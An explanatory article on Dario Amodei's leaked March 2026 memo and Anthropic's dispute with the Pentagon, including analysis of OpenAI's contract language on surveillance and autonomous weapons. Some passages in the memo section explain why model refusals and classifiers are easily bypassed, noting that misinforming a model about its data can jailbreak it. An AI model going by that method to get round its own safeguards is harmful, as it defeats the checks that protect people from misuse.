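# Dario Amodei's leaked memo on OpenAI and the Trump administration (March 2026)

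## What happened before Amodei wrote the memo?

On 27 February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote a post of about 1,600 words to his staff attacking a rival company, OpenAI, and the administration of President Donald Trump. The news site The Information published the post on 4 March, and most people now call it a memo. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and by late evening OpenAI had announced a deal to put its models on the classified network of the US Department of Defense. The Trump administration calls this department the Department of War (DoW), and it is also known as the Pentagon.

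### The companies and their customer

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is a program that learns patterns from enormous amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, write code and, given the right tools, carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which does much the same. Amodei worked at OpenAI until 2020. He and other former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is among Amodei's fiercest rivals, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026) in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, reports that the founders had left OpenAI over safety.

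Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, were the main figures on the government's side. Michael handled the talks with Anthropic.

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since November 2024, at first through Palantir, a software company with many military clients. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security users that could analyse Top Secret documents. These dates come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit Anthropic later brought. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

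The contract at issue dates from July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes. Although the four awards had the same ceiling, Claude was still the only model available in the military's classified systems in February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

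### The two exceptions and "any lawful use"

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that lists what they may not do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no person involved. These are the two exceptions, which Anthropic also calls its red lines.

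The limits were terms in a contract. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reported that Anthropic also enforced them through safeguards in the model itself. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a later and more detailed account that differs. The judge treated it as undisputed that the policy was "a purely contractual limit" for the Pentagon's work, that Anthropic could not enforce it technologically, and that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

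Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have minded the two exceptions until autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million staff access to AI models. The Pentagon then told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. From 4 December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

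Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and he gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

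The policy therefore applied to every supplier. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military work. One person told Axios that staff doing this work mostly wanted help with PowerPoint slides. Classified work was harder to agree on. By mid-February xAI had reportedly accepted the clause at every level of classification, while OpenAI and Google were still negotiating. One official admitted that the quarrel with Anthropic helped the Pentagon show the other companies what to expect in those talks.

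### The Pentagon's case

The officials' first argument was about who should make military decisions. Congress and the courts set the limits on military force, and within those limits the president and his appointees choose which operations go ahead. A company that sells software to the military has no such authority. The department wrote that it would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of how it made operational decisions. Michael told reporters in early February that an AI company could not sell to the Department of War and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things".

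They also had a practical complaint. A senior administration official told Axios, in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, that there was a large grey area around what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. The official said the military could not negotiate each case with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. As an example, Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to telephone the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The department also maintained that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking people out of targeting decisions, so by its own account it was objecting to a supplier's veto.

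The official's other example is weaker. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, an Anthropic executive supposedly asked someone at Palantir whether Claude had played a part, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. According to the court record, Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company had no objection to the use of its tools in the operation Michael complained about.

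Anthropic and the Pentagon largely agreed about who had authority. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could drop Claude and buy from someone else. They disagreed about whether a supplier may sell a product for most lawful purposes but withhold it for two. On surveillance, the word "lawful" mattered most because Amodei complained that the law permitted too much.

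### 24 to 26 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck's account, which went undisputed in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He set a deadline of Friday 27 February, at 5:00 p.m. according to the court and 5:01 p.m. according to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026). If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by then, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it deems essential to national security.

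A supply chain risk designation is a legal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Congress feared attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry, so it created the power that Hegseth later used. It defined the risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system, plant unwanted functions in it or otherwise subvert it, to spy on it or degrade it. Before using the power, the Defense Secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the step is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. He may then exclude the supplier from sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command and control, or weapons. The statute gives him no authority over other agencies or over a defense contractor's unrelated business with the supplier.

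The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Nolan noted that officials normally reserve such measures for companies like China's Huawei or the Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky. As of September 2026, Anthropic was still the only American company ever to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

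The Pentagon sent new contract language overnight before Anthropic answered. A company spokesperson said that it made "virtually no progress" because the supposed compromise came with legalese that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. On Thursday 26 February, Amodei publicly refused, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

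Amodei gave a separate reason for each exception. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is fairly harmless alone, but powerful AI could automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, and do so for very large numbers of people. Amodei did support using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

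Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and said fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical. But he wrote that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the guardrails for deploying them did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The second exception could therefore lapse as the technology improves, unlike the first.

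Amodei also called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security.

Michael responded on X by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the US military personally. Altman took Anthropic's side. He told staff on Thursday that OpenAI would push for the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its own talks about classified work. In a CNBC interview, he questioned the Pentagon's threats and said of Anthropic, "I mostly trust them as a company".

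### 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. Eastern time, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social, that the United States would never allow "A RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" to dictate how its military fights. He accused Anthropic of trying to force the Pentagon to obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period.

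Hegseth followed with a post on X at 5:14 p.m., according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over the military's operational decisions. He said he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. He called the decision final.

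That last prohibition went well beyond the statute. Taken literally, it would have barred a defense contractor from using Claude to answer customer emails. A government lawyer conceded in court on 24 March that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all", but Anthropic and its customers had no such assurance on the evening of 27 February. Neither post cited a law. The formal designation came later, in letters dated 3 March that Anthropic received on 4 March. Courts have since split over the Pentagon's use of two different statutes. A federal judge in California held one designation unlawful, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

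Some agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that Friday, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude.

OpenAI held an all-staff meeting that afternoon, just after Trump's post. Altman told employees that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging and that the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. A few hours later he announced on X that the two sides had a deal. The exact time of his announcement is uncertain, but O'Brien and Toropin did not mention a deal in a report stamped 7:10 p.m., and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After Anthropic Dustup* (2026) had the news by 11:29 p.m. Eastern time (8:29 p.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based).

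Altman wrote that the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles of prohibiting domestic mass surveillance and keeping humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. He praised the Pentagon's "deep respect for safety" and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company. To many readers, OpenAI seemed to have obtained on Friday night what the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for requesting that afternoon. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* called the conditions "functionally identical". Amodei strongly disagreed, and he wrote to his staff that day to explain why.

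## What is the memo, and what does it say?

The memo was a message on Anthropic's staff chat program, Slack. It went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The Information published the full text five days after Amodei wrote it. In the AI news roundup *AI #158*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the word "memo" didn't quite fit something Amodei had clearly written quickly and in anger.

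The text is genuine. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (5 March 2026), Amodei apologised for the tone of "a post internal to the company" and said that Anthropic had neither leaked it nor told anyone else to. He did not dispute any of the wording that the press had quoted.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, leads the company through essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). This writing rarely leaks. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, found only one earlier case, a note from the summer of 2025 about courting investors in the Gulf. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei could write to his staff so quickly and plainly because his messages had stayed private. Amodei later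 told The Economist that the memo was an unpolished message in the informal manner he uses with employees, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo* (2026). That informality is useful context for some of the memo's numbers and insults.

Most people know the memo from excerpts, because The Information is a subscription site. The Decoder, The Daily Beast's *Top CEO Exposes Rival's 'Dictator-Style Praise to Trump'*, TechRadar's *'Straight up lies'* and a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal 'Straight Up Lies'* together quote roughly 400 of its 1,600 words. These excerpts include the best-known lines, but nothing Amodei wrote about engineers posted with the customer, the Pentagon's legal surveillance powers, or the terms Anthropic had requested but not obtained. Mowshowitz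 discussed all three in a point-by-point commentary, which is also the best guide to the order of Amodei's points.

### The attack on OpenAI's safeguards

Most of the memo is about OpenAI. Amodei seems to have begun with how the company was presenting its new deal. He called its messaging "mendacious" and used the phrase "straight up lies". He also picked out "safety layer", OpenAI's term for the technical safeguards that would surround its models on the Pentagon's network.

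He then explained to his staff why he thought such safeguards "mostly do not work". A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, but the two exceptions depend on facts that are usually missing from the text and data the model receives. These include whether a person will review its output before a weapon fires, whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans or foreigners, and whether a customer supplied those records with consent or somebody bought them "in sketchier ways". If an analyst asks a model to work out from phone locations where a group of people meet, the request could look exactly the same whether the phones are in Tehran or Chicago.

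Amodei added that jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse, are common. He wrote that a jailbreak is often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing".

He estimated that, overall, these approaches were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" when applied to military work. He presented this as Anthropic's "general sense" and granted that the safeguards did not have "zero efficacy". The quoted text includes no measurement, and the percentages look like a figure of speech.

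Amodei next turned to Palantir, Anthropic's partner in its government work. During the negotiations, Palantir had offered a classifier, a separate program that would supposedly detect and block forbidden uses. Amodei thought little of it and wrote that Palantir had assumed Anthropic's problem was "some unhappy employees", who needed something to placate them or to make what was happening "invisible to them". By his account, Palantir was openly offering a way to reassure staff. The Decoder reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both received the offer, while Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI never did. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on defense, so the anecdote is better evidence of what Palantir offered Anthropic than of the safeguards OpenAI adopted.

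OpenAI also planned to send its own engineers, known in the industry as forward-deployed engineers, to work alongside the Pentagon, where they could watch how it used the models. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic already did the same thing, but that engineers could look at only a small fraction of the queries. Mowshowitz accepts that limit but thinks the criticism misses the purpose, because checking a sample could still catch a customer who often broke the rules, and the risk of getting caught might deter the customer from trying.

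After discussing the safeguards, Amodei wrote that the "main reason" OpenAI had accepted the deal and Anthropic had not was that "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses". He was making the same charge against Altman that he had just made against Palantir.

### The negotiations

Most of the memo's factual claims about the Pentagon talks are in the middle, which has received less attention than the insults. Altman had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every company, and some accounts suggested that Anthropic could already have had them. Amodei denied this, telling his staff that Anthropic had requested some of the things OpenAI got, alongside its other demands, and that the Pentagon had turned them down.

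Mowshowitz believes Amodei but distinguishes between individual clauses and the whole contract. Every term in a negotiation depends on the others, so the Pentagon could well have refused Anthropic a particular clause and still been willing to offer it OpenAI's whole contract. Mowshowitz is confident that Anthropic could have had that contract, even on the Saturday, but did not want it because it would not have protected the two exceptions. If so, Amodei's statement that OpenAI had obtained a deal he could not get is true of individual clauses but doubtful for the whole contract.

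Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon has legal authority to conduct some surveillance inside the United States, and that anyone who suggested otherwise was wrong. This mattered because OpenAI's contract allowed "all lawful purposes", which does not exclude any lawful domestic surveillance.

Amodei's most specific claim is that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Bulk acquired data includes the commercial records that he had publicly warned about the day before. According to the memo, the phrase was the one line in the contract that "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about". He called the request "very suspicious", and Anthropic refused it. Mowshowitz noted that the story fitted earlier reporting.

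Amodei argued that the Pentagon's existing policy on human control over autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was not "a real constraint" because the Pentagon could change it. The directive is an internal policy, not a law, and Amodei wrote that the requirement for a human in the loop was "set during the Biden admin" and could be "changed unilaterally by Pete Hegseth". Mowshowitz reads the memo as conceding that the policy, as it stood, was enough to satisfy Anthropic's second exception. But a contract that only required the Pentagon to follow its own policy would protect Anthropic only as long as Hegseth left the policy unchanged.

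### Altman, Trump and the "real reasons"

Amodei thought that when Altman expressed support for Anthropic on Thursday and Friday, he was "presenting himself as a peacemaker and dealmaker" while weakening Anthropic's position. If OpenAI appeared to have won the same red lines by being reasonable, Anthropic would look stubborn, fewer people would defend it, and the administration would face less political backlash for punishing it. Amodei wrote that Altman wanted to make it easier for the administration "to punish us", and he called the effort "spin/gaslighting".

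Mowshowitz had the same suspicion that Friday night and says it was understandable for Amodei to write it then. He later came to think that OpenAI had mainly been trying to calm the dispute, and that Amodei's account of Altman's intentions was too harsh.

The memo's most quoted sentence is about the government. Amodei told his staff that there were "real reasons" why the Pentagon and the administration "do not like us", and he listed five:

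- Anthropic had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and "Greg" had "donated a lot". Greg is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.
- Anthropic had not "given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)".
- Anthropic had supported regulation of AI, which went against the administration's agenda.
- Anthropic had told the truth about policy questions such as job losses from AI.
- Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity", where others had colluded with the government to produce "safety theater" for employees.

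The Decoder's quotation of the fifth item stops at "integrity". The Daily Beast printed the rest, which is more serious because in it Amodei accuses OpenAI of putting on a show with the Pentagon. He also swore to his staff that practically everyone he had dealt with, including the Pentagon, Palantir and Anthropic's own political consultants, had assumed Anthropic also wanted to pacify employees.

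This sentence's place in the memo is a little uncertain because Mowshowitz set it aside to discuss separately as the paragraph that caused the damage. It is about 110 words long, or roughly 7% of the text.

Amodei ended more cheerfully, writing that the spin was "not working very well on the general public or the media". He said people mostly found OpenAI's deal "sketchy or suspicious" and saw Anthropic as "the heroes (we're #2 in the App Store now!)". The spin was working on "some Twitter morons", but he did not think they mattered. He was worried about OpenAI's employees: "Due to selection effects, they're sort of a gullible bunch". He presumably meant that they were not a random sample, because people inclined to distrust Altman had already left OpenAI or had never joined. Even so, he thought it important to push back on the stories Altman was "peddling" to them.

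This ending helps explain why Amodei wrote the memo. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei wanted to give his staff the technical facts so they could argue with Altman's version on Twitter and elsewhere. If so, he expected them to repeat the arguments outside the company, though probably not the wording.

### When did he write it?

In his apology on 5 March, Amodei described the memo as six days old, which dates it to Friday 27 February. He said he wrote it "within a few hours" of Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the announcement of OpenAI's deal. The Information also reported that he sent it that Friday.

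Amodei's boast that Claude was second in the App Store offers an independent check on when he wrote the memo, because Claude did not stay there for long. Figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, relayed by Digital Today, put Claude sixth among free apps on Wednesday, fourth on Thursday and second on Saturday. They include no ranking for Friday, but CNBC, quoted by Slashdot, reported that Claude had reached second place "by late Friday". Claude overtook ChatGPT on Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* says it was first by Saturday evening. Amodei's remark was therefore true from late Friday until some time on Saturday, which fits his account and rules out Sunday or later.

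The ranking fits both Friday night and Saturday morning. Amodei already had a view of how the public and the media were taking OpenAI's deal, which might suggest a slightly later hour, since the news was only a few hours old on Friday night. But there is no good reason to doubt Friday night, because Anthropic is in San Francisco, three hours behind Washington, and he had evidently been reading the reaction on Twitter.

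Amodei was responding to the deal as OpenAI first described it. On Monday 2 March, after complaints from employees and the public, OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance to its contract. By the time the memo appeared two days later, some of his criticism was about terms that had changed.

### Misquotations

Amodei used "dictator-style praise" to describe how Altman talks about Trump, but reports have distorted this phrase more than any other in the memo. Editor J, in *Anthropic CEO's Leaked Internal Memo*, wrote that Amodei had applied it to OpenAI's pursuit of Pentagon contracts, which he had not. Tangermann, writing for Futurism, wrote that Amodei had criticised the president for accepting such praise from "other AI leaders", but Amodei named only Altman.

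Semafor reported that the memo called Trump "a petty dictator", but those words are not in any of the quoted passages. The memo did liken praise of Trump to the praise that dictators get, and the comparison reportedly infuriated people in the administration. Amodei was describing Altman's manner, however, so the insult to the president was indirect.

Other outlets conveyed the meaning of the phrase but left out the rest of the list. Sherwood News' *Amodei told staff that Anthropic was targeted* gave the lack of praise as the reason for Anthropic's trouble, although Amodei listed five reasons and put donations ahead of praise. The Information was more careful and wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic "in part" over praise. Sherwood also reported that Amodei told staff that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund. The Daily Beast and The Decoder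 quote him as writing only "a lot", and both outlets added the sum themselves to explain what he meant.

The Decoder's summary also misapplies the 80% figure. It says that Amodei attacked OpenAI's contract as "80% safety theater", but the sentence it quotes is about "these kinds of approaches", meaning technical safeguards such as refusals and classifiers. Amodei does not call OpenAI a "threat to safety" in any quoted passage either. To call a protection safety theater is to say that it does very little. Amodei's separate objection to the contract was that "all lawful purposes" left the Pentagon free to do things Anthropic had tried to rule out in writing.

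## Were OpenAI's contract terms weaker than what Anthropic wanted?

On Saturday 28 February, the day after Amodei wrote the memo, OpenAI published part of its contract for the first time. In a blog post, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it quoted two paragraphs and explained how it thought they protected its red lines.

On paper, OpenAI's terms were weaker than what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to give up two uses of its model even where the law allowed them. OpenAI's clauses mostly prohibited the same uses only where an existing law or policy already did. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to strengthen the surveillance terms, which brought them much closer to what Anthropic wanted, but they did not change the weapons terms.

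Anthropic never published its draft, so the terms it wanted are known only from its public descriptions, a few quoted phrases and accounts from people who knew about the talks.

### The clauses of 28 February

The first sentence lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, found that these conditions add little restriction. Requiring consistency with applicable law repeats the word "lawful". Operational requirements are whatever the department needs. The protocols are the vaguest condition, because none are well established yet and the Pentagon could probably write them itself. The sentence therefore forbids only what the law already forbids, although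 an illegal use would also break the contract and give OpenAI grounds to end it.

Under OpenAI's weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not restrict it. Anthropic's exception had no such condition.

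The word "direct" also leaves some room for interpretation. According to The Decoder, Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, pointed out that a model could be part of an autonomous weapons system as long as it did not make the final decision.

The same sentence bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but again only those that need a human's approval "under the same authorities". The next sentence calls for rigorous testing of any AI in autonomous weapons before deployment. It cites the Pentagon's policy on those weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, by its date of 25 January 2023, and that directive already required such testing.

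The second paragraph covers surveillance. When the Pentagon handles "private information" for intelligence purposes, it must comply with a list of authorities:

- the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches
- the National Security Act of 1947
- the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, known as FISA
- Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering
- Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose

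All of these bound the Pentagon before it had a contract with OpenAI. The next sentence may not add a new limit. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons", a legal term that covers citizens and permanent residents, but it ends with the words "as consistent with these authorities", and "unconstrained" implies that constrained monitoring is acceptable. A final sentence bars the system's use in domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other law.

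OpenAI argued that this was enough because the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, so a contract for lawful uses excludes it. The history of the listed authorities casts doubt on this. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one section of FISA, and collected data on millions of people in dragnets under Executive Order 12333. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran those programmes, and the lawyers who approved them thought they were lawful.

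Several outside lawyers thought the 28 February text did little to restrict the department beyond requiring that its use be lawful. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, summarised it as "DOW gets to use OpenAI's AI system for all lawful purposes. The end." He added that the only other real limit was the department's own policy, which the department could change. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, said he increasingly thought the terms "were not substantive restrictions on what DoD could do". Howard and Versweyveld quote both of them, along with Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, who endorsed OpenAI employee Leo Gao's view that the wording after "all lawful use" was mostly "window dressing". Carson has a tie to Anthropic, which helps to finance Public First, a political fund he co-founded, as The Intercept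 (2026) disclosed.

### Why buying Americans' data can be legal

Whether the word "lawful" protects anyone from surveillance depends mostly on commercially acquired data. Apps and websites collect people's locations, browsing and purchases, and brokers sell the records. Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy these records too. If it bought enough of them and analysed them with AI, he said, it could in effect conduct mass surveillance, and no current law prohibits that.

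Amodei made the same argument in a CBS interview on the evening of the break. He described the government buying data from private firms and analysing it in bulk with AI, and said this "actually isn't illegal. It was just never useful before the era of AI", according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). An agency that had to pay people to read millions of location trails would learn little from most of them. Amodei thought Congress should eventually settle the matter, and that Anthropic should keep its position until then.

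"Isn't illegal" is a little too definite. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant for electronic location tracking. The executive branch evidently believes it doesn't need one to buy the same kind of record. Laperruque writes that it has never published its reasoning, despite years of questions from members of Congress, and that no independent court has reviewed the practice. A court might find that some of these purchases violate the Fourth Amendment. For now, the Pentagon acts on its own view of the law, and a contract for "all lawful purposes" gives OpenAI no separate standard to hold it to.

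### The phrase the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to delete

The memo claims that the Pentagon would agree to a deal only if the phrase "analysis of bulk acquired data" were deleted. If that is true, the two sides were by then arguing about one practice, which the Pentagon considered legal and Anthropic did not want to assist.

Other accounts support Amodei. The Decoder cites anonymous sources who said that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans, including their locations, browsing histories and credit card transactions. Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that late in the talks, Anthropic offered for the first time to let the Pentagon use Claude on material gathered under FISA, as long as Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. He writes that the Pentagon was also ready to compromise but insisted on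 that analysis. Mowshowitz relied partly on private sources and warned that they could be mistaken or lying. The accounts may also share sources, some of them perhaps at Anthropic, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

The Pentagon described the talks differently, telling CBS that it had agreed in principle to both of Anthropic's restrictions and wanted a deal. Amodei replied in the interview that the department's drafts only appeared to concede, because they came with conditions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". In one example Michael has given of the wording, the department would affirm that it had "appropriate human oversight" and would keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw "as appropriate" as a loophole, since the Pentagon could decide that an override was not appropriate.

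After OpenAI's amendment, a Pentagon official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". None of these statements addresses the deleted phrase. The deletion could have an innocent explanation, since the words Amodei quoted do not mention Americans and, unless the rest of the sentence did, might also have covered foreign data, which Anthropic was happy for the Pentagon to analyse. But the Pentagon could then have proposed adding "of Americans" to the phrase instead of deleting it, and the reports that it wanted Americans' data in particular make this explanation less likely.

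### One file of phone locations

The US Special Operations Command has bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. Laperruque calculated that if only 1% of those users were Americans, the military would have acquired location data on nearly a million Americans.

Suppose an analyst asks OpenAI's model to reconstruct the daily movements of everyone in a purchased data file who lives in Chicago. Under the 28 February text, the Pentagon could defend this fairly easily. The government considers the purchase lawful, so the contract's first sentence permits the use. The surveillance paragraph restricts only "private information", and the Pentagon could argue that a record anyone can buy is not private. Axios read the wording the same way, reporting that it would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs". Even if the records counted as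 private, the analyst would only have to follow laws that the government believes it is already following. A search limited to one city is also arguably not "unconstrained".

OpenAI rejected this reading. A spokesperson said that the Pentagon had not asked for such analysis and that the agreement did not permit it "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", according to a report carried by TechYes. The spokesperson cited the ban on "unconstrained monitoring" and existing law, but neither clearly rules out the Chicago request.

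The amendment of 2 March makes the request much harder to defend. Its first sentence prohibits anyone, consistent with applicable laws, from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covers phone locations and data from fitness apps. An analyst who asks where Chicagoans go each day is deliberately tracking them.

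Bullock called the new wording a significant improvement. Carson agreed that it would go beyond existing law if the Pentagon carried it out in good faith. Three days after the memo, OpenAI had obtained something close to what Anthropic had asked for on this point.

Now suppose the analyst is looking for a foreign smuggling network. She asks the model to find every phone that passed any of forty addresses abroad and to trace each one's movements over the next six months. Several thousand of the phones belong to American travellers who have since flown home, so the model also maps their houses, workplaces and places of worship. She knew this would happen, but it was not her aim.

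The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" matter a great deal here. Laperruque explains that when the government buys data under Executive Order 12333, it assumes the data will include some Americans and treats their inclusion as incidental. On that view, the analyst has not intentionally surveilled anyone in the United States. Tillipman, an associate dean for government procurement law at George Washington University, warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products or has procedures for handling them, and the published text does neither.

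Carson, writing as an imaginary "evil" Pentagon lawyer, suggested further ways around the amendment. The lawyer would argue that analysing purchased records is not surveillance, because FISA defines surveillance as the interception of communications. "Tracking" and "monitoring" both suggest ongoing activity, so a single question about who was near a certain mosque on a certain day would be neither. The lawyer would also point out that the department merely "understands" the clause to prohibit these things.

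The argument from FISA seems weak, because the amendment expressly mentions the "use" of commercially acquired information, and courts usually avoid readings that make words redundant. The argument about single questions is harder to dismiss, because a thousand separate questions could reveal as much about a neighbourhood as continuous monitoring would.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, named the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction because these agencies use a lot of purchased data, but he asks whether they could have another part of the Pentagon run searches for them. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe some parts of the deal's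 language, and noted that the exclusion would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work. OpenAI did not publish a contract clause for the exclusion.

The amendment also didn't settle who interprets its terms. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's clauses refer to laws and policies that, as Tillipman points out, the Pentagon interprets first and often alone. If OpenAI objected to the smuggling search, it would probably be doing so months after the analyst had her answer.

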